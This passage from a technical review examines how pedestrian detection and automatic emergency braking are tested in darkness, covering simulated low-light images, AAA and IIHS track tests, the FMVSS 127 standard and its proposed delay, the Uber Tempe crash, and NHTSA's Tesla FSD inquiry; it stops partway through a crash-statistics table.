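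A common shortcut combines photon noise and read noise into a single bell curve. *ELVIS* (2025) warns that this works in bright light but not in low light. A pixel that collects one electron on average will collect none 37% of the time and can never collect fewer than zero, but a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives a negative count 16% of the time.

Noise also differs from camera to camera. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) describes how to calibrate a noise model to a specific camera. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) argues that sensors' circuits vary too much for physical formulas to cover every source of noise, and uses a trained network to help reproduce it. For a test of one car model, calibrating the noise model to that car's camera is probably enough.

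Researchers can also darken a scene in the camera, with a shorter exposure or a grey filter. This produces real photon noise, but Rueff and colleagues point out that the light still has a daylight spectrum and that a filter may let through a different share of near-infrared than of visible light.

These methods don't change where the light in a scene comes from, so a uniformly darkened street keeps its daylight shadows and has no headlamps, glare or dark roadside beyond the beams. Čech tried to add lamps with software that used a single daytime image to estimate how far away each pixel was, built a rough 3D surface and calculated where a lamp's light would fall. A trained network then made the result look like a night photograph. The distance estimates sometimes placed oncoming cars too close, which would also light them wrongly, and some versions of the network removed the light added earlier.

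### Learned translation and rendered scenes

Image generators can turn a daytime image into a night-time one in one step, but may alter what is in it. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) applied two rule-based tools and four generators to 40 daytime driving images. Three vision-language models judged whether each result looked like night and kept the same objects. They accepted 96% of the night images from the two best generators, but 13% and 16% of those from the rule-based tools.

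Across night, fog, rain and snow, nearly all the rejected images from one rule-based tool failed only because they looked unrealistic. Most rejected images from two of the generators failed only because of changes in the scene.

Acceptance by such judges is also a doubtful measure of a good night test. They accepted only 18% of one generator's night images, apparently because the images were so dark that objects were hard to recognise. Objects are also hard to recognise on a real unlit road, so selecting the images that judges like could leave a set of easy, well-lit night scenes. Ruck and colleagues did not run a detector on the images.

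A rendered simulation calculates how light travels from each lamp to each surface and on to the camera. *NPSim* (2025) proposes to do this from daytime photographs, by estimating the shapes and materials in the scene and then tracing light from night-time sources. In a fully simulated scene, the software sets the position of every object, so it can label pedestrians that a human annotator might miss. But the image is only as accurate as the simulation's models of clothing, lamps, lens and sensor.

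| Method | What it reproduces | Main errors | Do the original labels still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dimming | low pixel values | too little noise, daylight shadows, no lamps | yes |
| Darkening with noise | low pixel values and sensor noise | daylight shadows, no lamps or glare | yes |
| Learned translation | lamps, reflections, dark sky | altered objects, noise unlike the sensor's | not always |
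| Rendered simulation | lamps, distances, exact positions | inaccurate materials, flare or noise | yes, if the whole scene is simulated |

### Tests that compare two versions of an image

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as expected. It doesn't need the correct answer for either input. *DeepTest* (2017) applied the idea to networks that steer a car. When only the lighting or weather changes, the steering angle should stay about the same, though not identical, because several angles can be safe. *DeepRoad* (2018) used learned image translation to change the scene, and *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) inserted extra objects into images to test whether detectors still found the original ones.

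For darkness, the rule could be that the detector must find every pedestrian in the darkened image that it found in the daytime one, with a box in about the same place. In the paired example above, the detector found 235 of its 380 daytime pedestrians again at night, or 62%. A team could run this test on millions of unlabelled images.

*MarMot* (2023) notes that a pass doesn't prove the detector is right. Under this rule, as under the one Hu and colleagues propose, a person missed in both images doesn't count as a failure. A failure isn't always the detector's fault, because an image generator may have erased the pedestrian. If the darkened image has less than one electron per pixel, it may contain nothing to detect. The team needs to set the darkest level at which the rule applies, based on the lighting in the operational design domain (ODD), and shouldn't relax that limit just because the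 camera records too little there.

### Whether synthetic night predicts real night

Pais and colleagues used the four-step method to darken images of 500 brightly lit people. They did this once with the gain unchanged and once with the gain raised to compensate, as a camera would normally do. The table gives the detector's mAP:

| Average electrons per pixel | Gain unchanged | Gain raised |
|---|---|---|
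| 235 | 27% | 30% |
| 101 | 23% | 28% |
| 33 | 18% | 27% |
| 14 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |

Much of the collapse in accuracy with unchanged gain came from low pixel values rather than noise, since raising the gain adds no photons. A synthetic test that sets the gain wrongly can therefore make a detector look far worse than it would be on the road. The real photographs showed the decline in less detail because their darkest group ranged from 3 to 34 electrons.

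To check the method against real darkness, the researchers paired bright photographs of people with real low-light ones, aiming for boxes of similar size. They darkened each bright image to the light level of its partner, then ran the detector on both sets. They did this three times with 500 pairs:

| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real low light | 30 ± 2% |
| Darkened with noise, gain matched | 31 ± 1% |
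| Simply dimmed, gain matched | 33 ± 1% |
| Simply dimmed, gain unchanged | 26 ± 1% |

Darkening with noise came closest, but the experiment is a weak test of whether the method predicts failures. On the real photographs, the detector did about as well with dark people as with bright ones, so there was hardly any night-time loss to predict. It is also unclear whether the people were properly matched by size, because the printed formula minimises the signed difference in area rather than its absolute value, which would select the largest dark people instead of those closest in size. The photographs came from a consumer camera. Most of the researchers work for Dotphoton, a company that sells software for raw images.

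Matching average scores isn't enough either. Hashemi and colleagues used two image generators, one trained on images from wildlife cameras, and both lowered the detector's score by nearly the same amount, possibly for different reasons.

A simulator should reproduce how performance declines as light falls. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues similarly that, for artificial rain, the setting on the rain machine matters less than whether perception degrades as it does in real rain. For darkness, suppose recall on real images is 80% at 4 lux, 55% at 1 lux and 15% at 0.2 lux. A simulator that gives 60%, 50% and 40% has the same average but doesn't show the steep drop at 0.2 lux.

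The comparison should use the same scenes and an unchanged detector. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates real driving videos frame by frame. It tests three fixed networks, for steering, drivable road and lane lines. With matched scenes, engineers can check whether a system fails on the same objects, not just whether it fails equally often.

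*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports an agreement rate of 89% for scenes inside a car, meaning that the system was right in both versions or wrong in both in 89% of cases. This figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which would be 82% if the system were right 90% of the time in each version and the two results were unrelated.

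The team also has to decide before the test how large a difference between real and simulated recall it will accept. A finding of "no significant difference" can mean only that the test was too small. With 400 real and 400 simulated pedestrians in a band and a recall of about 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±7 points. Even identical results would not show that the simulator is accurate to within 5 points, which would take about 740 pedestrians of each kind.

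Using DarkDriving's pairs of day and night images, an engineer could darken each daytime image, run the same detector on it and on the real night image, and compare the results for each car under each of the 12 lighting set-ups. A similar test for pedestrians would need people or dummies standing in the same places by day and at night, with the illuminance measured at each position.

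## Track tests in the dark and the rules that use them

Tests on recorded or synthetic images measure only the detector. A track test, usually of pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), measures whether the car stops for a pedestrian in real darkness.

### How a track test works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, describes a typical method. AAA drove each car at 25 mph along a straight, dry road towards a dummy the size of an average man, with moving legs. The dummy stood on a low robotic platform, which received the car's position by radio and used it to time the dummy's crossing.

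The dummy started 4 m from the middle of the car's path and reached walking speed, 3.1 mph, within the first metre. If the car didn't slow down, the middle of its bumper would hit the dummy. Assuming the dummy accelerated steadily over that first metre, it took about 3.6 seconds to reach the middle of the path, so the car was about 40 m away when the dummy started to move.

At night the cars used their low beams on a track without street lamps. The driver held the speed steady until the car gave a collision warning, then released the accelerator within half a second and neither braked nor steered. AAA repeated any run in which the car was more than 1 mph off the target speed or more than 0.3 m from the middle of the lane. Each car made five valid runs per condition.

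Testers use different pass criteria. AAA reports how often a car avoids the dummy, while IIHS has based its scores on the average reduction in speed. In AAA's night test, a Honda Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs and a Chevrolet Malibu in one. Yet their average speed reductions were close, at about 51% and 47%, because the Malibu slowed in three of the four runs in which it hit the dummy.

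Five runs can't establish that a car is reliable. A car that avoids the dummy only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five runs.

The result also depends on the headlamps, the camera, the detector, the tracker, the software that decides when to brake, the brakes and the tyres. A collision therefore doesn't by itself show that the detector misclassified the pedestrian. In two night runs, the Malibu began to brake 8.8 m and 8.9 m from the dummy. It avoided the dummy in one run, braking at up to 1.03 g, and hit it at 22 mph in the other, where braking peaked at 0.69 g. Braking at 0.69 g over the whole distance would have slowed the car to about 5 mph, so it can have braked that hard for only about 2 m. Perhaps the brakes responded slowly or the software lost track of the dummy again.

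### AAA's results from 2019 and 2025

AAA first ran this night test in 2019, on four models. None of the cars gave a warning or braked in any of the 16 runs. In 2025, AAA tested newer versions of the same models, and they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, or 60%. The distances in the table are averages over the runs in which the car braked automatically:

| Model | Avoided at night, 2019 | Avoided at night, 2025 | Avoided by day, 2025 | Distance when braking began, night | Distance when braking began, day |
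|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 13.0 m | 12.3 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.2 m | did not brake |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8.2 m | 11.4 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 m | 10.4 m |

The day and night runs used the same cars, dummy and speed, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of darkness. The Accord and the Malibu avoided every collision by day. At night they braked about 3 m later, and in three of their ten runs they didn't brake at all. This suggests a problem with perception, because darkness doesn't affect the brakes. Engineers would need the detector's output from each run to find out whether it missed the dummy, gave it the wrong label or returned a box with too little confidence.

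The Tesla's results show that a simple count of hits and misses can mislead. In daylight it never braked automatically. It hit the dummy twice, at about 16 mph, and missed it three times by 14 to 22 cm. AAA credits those three misses to regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car once the driver lifts off the accelerator. But regenerative braking reached only 0.2 g. At that rate a car needs about 31 m to stop from 25 mph, and the warnings came 25 to 27 m from the dummy. The car therefore couldn't have stopped in time, and the dummy had probably walked clear of its path.

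At night the Tesla braked automatically in all five runs, but only after it had slowed to about 18 to 20 mph. A driver who ignored the warning would have been travelling faster at that point, and the test doesn't show whether the car would have braked earlier in that case.

AAA used the same four models, speed and scenario in both sets of tests, with low beams each time, so the results are largely comparable. The difference between them is also too large to be due to chance. But 60% is the average for four cars whose results ranged from 20% to 100%, and all four are saloons, so it is a poor estimate for new cars in general. The comparison also can't show what improved, because the newer cars may have better headlamps as well as better cameras and software.

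### From a separate night rating to a combined one

IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gives results for more models. IIHS ran two scenarios with the surrounding light below 1 lux. In one, an adult dummy crossed the road in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph. In the other, the dummy walked along the edge of the lane as the car approached at 25 or 37 mph. IIHS left out its daytime scenario of a child running from behind parked cars because few child pedestrians die at night.

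Each car made separate runs with low and high beams. IIHS then weighted the results according to which beam a driver would most likely be using, so a car that automatically switches to high beams received more credit for its high-beam results.

Of the first 23 vehicles that IIHS rated at night, only four earned the top rating, "superior". Seven were "advanced", eight were "basic" and four earned no credit. In daylight, 19 of the 23 earned one of the top two ratings. Those 19 included eight of the 12 that were rated "basic" or earned no credit at night, so a buyer who saw only the daytime rating would have had no warning of their poor night performance. IIHS based the night ratings of three Volkswagens on their daylight results. These cars used only radar to detect pedestrians, and IIHS presumably assumed that darkness would not affect their results.

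The Nissan Pathfinder was the only vehicle that avoided the dummy in every scenario, at every speed and with both high and low beams. Most of the cars rated "advanced" avoided it in the slower tests with high beams but struggled with low beams. A car could therefore earn an "advanced" rating and still perform poorly whenever oncoming traffic keeps the high beams off.

These results also help date the improvement AAA found. The 2022 Camry already avoided the crossing dummy at 25 mph with low beams, but the 2022 Malibu earned no credit.

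Since 2024, IIHS has combined day and night results in one pedestrian rating, with more emphasis on night performance. IIHS (2026) requires at least an "acceptable" rating for its Top Safety Pick award and a "good" one for Top Safety Pick+. The braking system must now be standard equipment, and every version of the car must have headlamps rated acceptable or good.

By March 2026, 45 vehicles had earned the higher award and another 18 the lower one. These numbers can't be compared with the four "superior" ratings of 2022, because the awards also depend on crash tests and the pedestrian rating has changed. Combining day and night results in one rating makes a weakness at night harder to spot, though the emphasis on night limits how much good daytime results can hide it.

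### Clothing as an untested assumption

In IIHS's standard test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. For a study published in January 2025, IIHS varied the clothing and the lighting. It tested three 2023 models at 25 mph, with an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and black trousers
- a reflective jacket with black trousers
- the black outfit with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern much like that on road workers' clothing
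- a white sweatshirt and white trousers

IIHS tested the crossing with no added light, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. The table gives the average reduction in speed, so 100% means the car always stopped in time. IIHS tried high beams only with the black outfit and no added light.

| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
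|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | |

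The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester hit it once.

Reflective strips on a person's limbs make a walking movement easy for human drivers to recognise, but neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for a dummy wearing them at any light level. Darkness alone can't explain this, because with 20 lux of added light the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for the dummy in plain black but didn't slow at all once IIHS added the strips. IIHS doesn't know the cause. The strips may have saturated the camera, or the detectors may have been trained on too few images of people dressed this way.

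The other outfits had no consistent effect. The reflective jacket helped the CX-5 on the darker road but not at 20 lux, and the CR-V never slowed for it. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did better at 10 lux than at 20. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but neither pale clothes nor more light reliably improved the results for these two cars.

The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the earlier night test. With low beams and no added light, it didn't slow at all for the dummy in black, whose clothes closely resembled those in the rating test. With high beams, it slowed by 40%, which fits the pattern among "advanced" cars in 2022.

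AAA repeated its own tests with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers that carried reflective material and met the highest US class for high-visibility clothing. By day, no car did worse with this outfit. At night the results diverged:

| Model | Avoided at night, ordinary clothing | Avoided at night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
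| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The total hardly changed, but the Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing and did not respond at all in the runs with reflective clothing. This is weak evidence on its own, because if clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in 12. But the CR-V, from the same manufacturer, also failed to respond to reflective clothing in IIHS's tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

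Passing a standard track test therefore shows only that a car brakes for people whose clothing reflects light roughly as the dummy's does. Road workers and emergency crews often wear clothing that reflects light differently, and they spend more time on dark roads than most people.

### The darkness tests in the US standard

Automakers must meet federal safety standards, whereas IIHS ratings are voluntary. A 2021 law required the US government to set minimum performance standards for automatic emergency braking, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA issued the standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. It applies to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

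FMVSS 127 includes three pedestrian scenarios in the dark, all with an adult dummy:

| What the pedestrian does | Car's speed |
|---|---|
| crosses from the right | 6 to 37 mph |
| stands in the car's path | 6 to 34 mph |
| walks along the car's path, away from the car | 6 to 40 mph |

The surrounding light must not exceed 0.2 lux, about the level of moonlight. The car has to pass each scenario with low beams and again with high beams, and it fails if it touches the dummy.

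These tests are stricter than the IIHS tests were in 2022. The limit on ambient light is a fifth as high, the crossing test goes up to 37 mph instead of 25, and a car that hits the dummy gets no credit for slowing down first. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 14 m to stop from 25 mph and 32 m from 40 mph. A pedestrian at 32 m receives only about a fifth as much headlamp light as one at 14 m, so the detector has to recognise a much dimmer figure.

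Beyond these tests, the standard requires cars to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph and to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

The US government also rates new cars through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). It planned to add pedestrian braking to NCAP from model year 2026 but postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

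In Europe, the consumer programme Euro NCAP introduced night-time pedestrian tests in 2018. They have included pedestrians crossing under street lamps and walking along a road lit only by the car's headlamps. A car can do much better on a lit road than an unlit one. In IIHS's clothing study, the CX-5 cut its speed for the dummy in black by 30% without added light and by 84% with 20 lux. A good result under street lamps therefore wouldn't show that a car could pass the US tests.

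### The proposal to delay the standard

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

The 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a notice of proposed rulemaking, with 60 days for public comment after publication, though its headline suggests the change is final. Trade reports such as Land Line's *NHTSA* and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* also present the new deadline as settled.

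NHTSA argues that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary NCAP tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The announcement gives no figures, so it isn't clear how many models failed, at what speeds, or whether they failed with high beams as well as low beams. Land Line quotes a passage of the notice in which NHTSA also worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some cars.

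Manufacturers object to the standard itself as well as the deadline. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to block the standard, and the court has put the case on hold. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the group considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. The group's head, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but warned that without substantial changes, cars would brake unpredictably and manufacturers might withdraw some models.

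One of the group's main objections is to the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, which is unrelated to pedestrians in the dark. The worry about unpredictable braking is relevant to them, because detecting fainter pedestrians usually means more false alarms. Land Line reports that truck drivers have complained of their automatic brakes reacting to the shadow of an overpass. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of braking unexpectedly.

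In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary, noting that the industry already had more than five years to prepare. The group finds it odd that the government would postpone the standard while speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. It also wants NHTSA to keep the standard's requirements unchanged.

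Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also cites NHTSA's figure that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. This is weak evidence that cars could meet the standard in 2029, because all four of AAA's cars had pedestrian braking as standard equipment and two of them hit the dummy in most of their night runs.

The claim that the standard is impossible to meet is also doubtful, at least for the pedestrian tests. In 2022, the Pathfinder avoided a dummy walking along the road at 37 mph with either low or high beams, close to the 40 mph the standard requires. But IIHS tested crossings only up to 25 mph, and one model's results don't show that every manufacturer can match them by 2029, or do so without more false braking.

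Both sides can cite the poor results in the dark, which show why a binding test is needed and why many cars would fail it today. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The agency could keep the 2029 deadline for the daytime tests and postpone only those in the dark or at high speed, but its proposal postpones the whole standard.

### What the tests leave out

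The published tests cover only a few conditions. AAA and IIHS used straight, dry roads, and the US standard's pedestrian tests stop at 40 mph. None of the tests described here includes rain or the glare of oncoming headlamps, and the night scenarios in the AAA, IIHS and US standard tests all use an adult pedestrian.

The test cars are also in better condition than many on the road. Before its tests, AAA had dealers align the wheels of each car and calibrate the sensors, except on the Tesla, whose maker doesn't require calibration. A car with a slightly misaligned camera or a dirty windscreen might react later.

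Manufacturers know the test conditions in advance, so they could tune their systems specifically to those conditions. IIHS says carmakers are working on performance in the dark because its ratings now emphasise it. Ratings are meant to encourage such work, and pedestrians benefit if the improvement carries over to other conditions.

There is no direct evidence that makers tune their systems narrowly to the tests. The clothing results are consistent with such tuning, since the CR-V earned a good night rating with the standard dummy but did not respond to a dummy in reflective clothing. But a maker could get the same result without considering the test if it trained its detector on ordinary street images, where few people would be wearing reflective strips.

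A test can be designed to make narrow tuning harder. IIHS announced fixed speeds of 12, 25 and 37 mph, while the US standard gives ranges, so a manufacturer has to prepare for every speed within them. Testers could also vary the clothing, choosing from a dozen outfits at random on the night and comparing the results with those for the standard dummy. A car that always avoids the standard dummy but often hits the others would have a problem that the published test can't detect, whether or not its maker had tuned it to the test.

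## What crashes show about darkness and missing assumptions

Track testers can test only the situations they have thought of. Crashes also happen in situations they haven't thought of, but crashes are harder to interpret than tests. The record of a night-time crash seldom shows whether the car failed to detect a person, wrongly predicted their path or braked too late.

### Tempe, second by second

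The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 is an exception, because the car logged the labels and predictions that its software produced. The investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists where the software expected the woman to go each time her label changed. She was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane:

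| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | radar: vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | lidar: other | standing still |
| 4.2 | lidar: vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | lidar: vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | lidar: vehicle and other by turns | standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | lidar: bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | lidar: bicycle | along the left lane |
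| 1.5 | lidar: other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | lidar: bicycle | along the car's own lane |

Because each new label erased the pedestrian's tracking history, the software kept switching between predicting that she would stand still and that she would follow a lane. It never predicted that she would cross the road. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, there was no room left to do so.

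The car was then about 22 m away and travelling at 43 mph. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, it needed about 27 m to stop. The built-in one-second delay used up most of the remaining time, and the software did not alert the operator until the delay ended.

Another limit would have weakened the braking even without the delay. The deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what other designs would have achieved:

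| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| At once, within the limits of the time | just over 30 mph |
| At once, building up four times as fast | just over 20 mph |
| At once, with all the braking the car was capable of | stops just short of her |

The last row uses the police's finding that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. None of these estimates depends on the light, because by 1.2 seconds before impact the software had detected the danger and its design determined how the car responded.

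### Whether darkness contributed

The evidence for blaming darkness comes from video. In both the driving system's forward video and a separate dashcam recording, the woman appears only about 2 seconds before impact. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. Her white shoes appear first, then the bicycle's wheel rims, as one would expect from headlamps that light a pedestrian's legs more strongly than her chest.

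Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar, although Uber's system also used its forward camera to classify objects. In daylight, the camera might have shown a person pushing a bicycle from much farther away and supplied the label that the other sensors never produced, but the NTSB did not establish whether it would have.

The road was not very dark, however. The nearest street lamps stood 14 m and 17 m before the point of impact, and both worked. The one broken lamp was 48 m past it. Four nights later, at about the same hour, a police officer in dark clothes stood near the woman's path with a bicycle while another officer drove the same car towards her at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the standing officer when the car was 194 m from the crash site.

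That distance is generous, because the driver was moving slowly and knew somebody would be there. Even so, it is nearly five times the distance at which the woman appeared in the videos. NTSB investigators at the scene could also see considerably more than the dashcam recording showed. The video is therefore poor evidence of what a person could see, though it may be a better guide to what a camera could record.

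Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 m and predicted that she would cross. The simulated car braked in time to avoid her. If the simulated cameras and lidar performed as they had that night, there was enough light and the old software was at fault. If the simulation assumed ideal sensors, as Volvo's did, it can't show whether the cause was the old software or the lack of light.

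In its simulation, Volvo assumed that its own emergency braking would detect the woman at 50 m and brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The result depends less on the 50 m figure than it seems to, because a camera that picked her up no sooner than Uber's did, at about 40 m, would still have had about 0.6 seconds to recognise her before the braking was due to start. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

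### The assumption that people use crosswalks

The NTSB identified an omission in Uber's software, which could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, which it never did for the woman in this crash.

Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered them on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. At the crash site, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, with signs telling people not to cross there.

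In Jackson and Zave's terms, the design relied on an assumption about the world that Uber's own training contradicted. Uber had also set no lighting limits for its tests, but this doesn't show that poor light caused the crash, since the software would have had the same flaw at noon. To find out how much darkness mattered, engineers would have to stage the same crossing by day and at night with the original software and compare the labels it assigned.

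### The operator's part

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but this was inconsistent with the tablet's records. The NTSB judged that the street lighting was good enough to give an attentive operator 2 to 4 seconds to react.

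Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB cites research showing that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's known limits, so its tests were safe only if the operator was watching the road. The company did little to make sure that operators paid attention.

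### Tesla and reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software works.

NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had by then counted nine crashes, including the fatal one, and was looking at six more incidents.

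In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla has since updated the software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects it doesn't know of every crash, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search.

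NHTSA's inquiry is about glare, fog and airborne dust, and largely leaves out ordinary darkness. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, uses "reduced visibility" to mean conditions that the car cannot clear. NHTSA explains in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness, just as wipers may clear rain. It asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, but not at night. Tesla could therefore answer in full without revealing how far away FSD recognises a pedestrian on an unlit road.

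The footnote also makes an assumption about lighting. Low-beam headlights reach only about 50 m, and they reveal a pedestrian in black only at a much shorter distance. The word "may" lets NHTSA include roads where headlights aren't enough, but the letter doesn't require Tesla to report on them separately.

Fog and dust also harm the image differently from darkness, by scattering light on its way to the camera and washing out contrast. Headlamps can make this worse by lighting up the fog. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the glare problem. Reading the sensor more directly might preserve detail that an image processor discards, but it can't increase the amount of light that reaches the sensor in the dark.

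Glare can occur at night, for example when oncoming headlamps shine into the camera, so the inquiry may include crashes after dark. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the date and time of each crash, which would let it separate night crashes from daytime ones. It also wants to know why Tesla changed the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. That change could affect drivers in any light.

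Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the inquiry without reporting any outcome.

Digital Trends also reports that just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators had not confirmed this. Flares and emergency lights marked the scene, so a lack of light is only one possible explanation. The software may also have failed because of the flashing lights or the unusual road layout.

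### Pedestrian braking in crash records

Researchers need many crashes and a comparison group to find out how often darkness matters. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes its researcher Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. She chose models on which PAEB was optional so that she could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it.

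The study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, used two methods. The first compares crashes per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for one year. It uses Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of rare events. In simplified form:

ln(expected crashes / insured vehicle years) = a + b × equipped + adjustments

Here "equipped" is 1 for a car with PAEB and 0 for one without, so e^b is the crash rate of equipped cars divided by that of unequipped cars. A ratio of 0.73 means a crash rate 27% lower with PAEB. The adjustments include headlight quality and the driver's age and gender.

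This method could mislead if people who pay for PAEB also drive more. The second method, quasi-induced exposure, deals with this by comparing pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that PAEB can't affect, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a light. Suppose that equipped cars have 136 pedestrian crashes and 2,000 of the other type, while unequipped cars have 100 and 1,000. The odds ratio is

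(136 / 2,000) / (100 / 1,000) = 0.68

The equipped cars had more pedestrian crashes in total, but their odds of having one were 32% lower after accounting for how much they were on the road.

The two methods agreed closely, with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer that caused injuries. For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing:

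| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash with PAEB |
|---|---|
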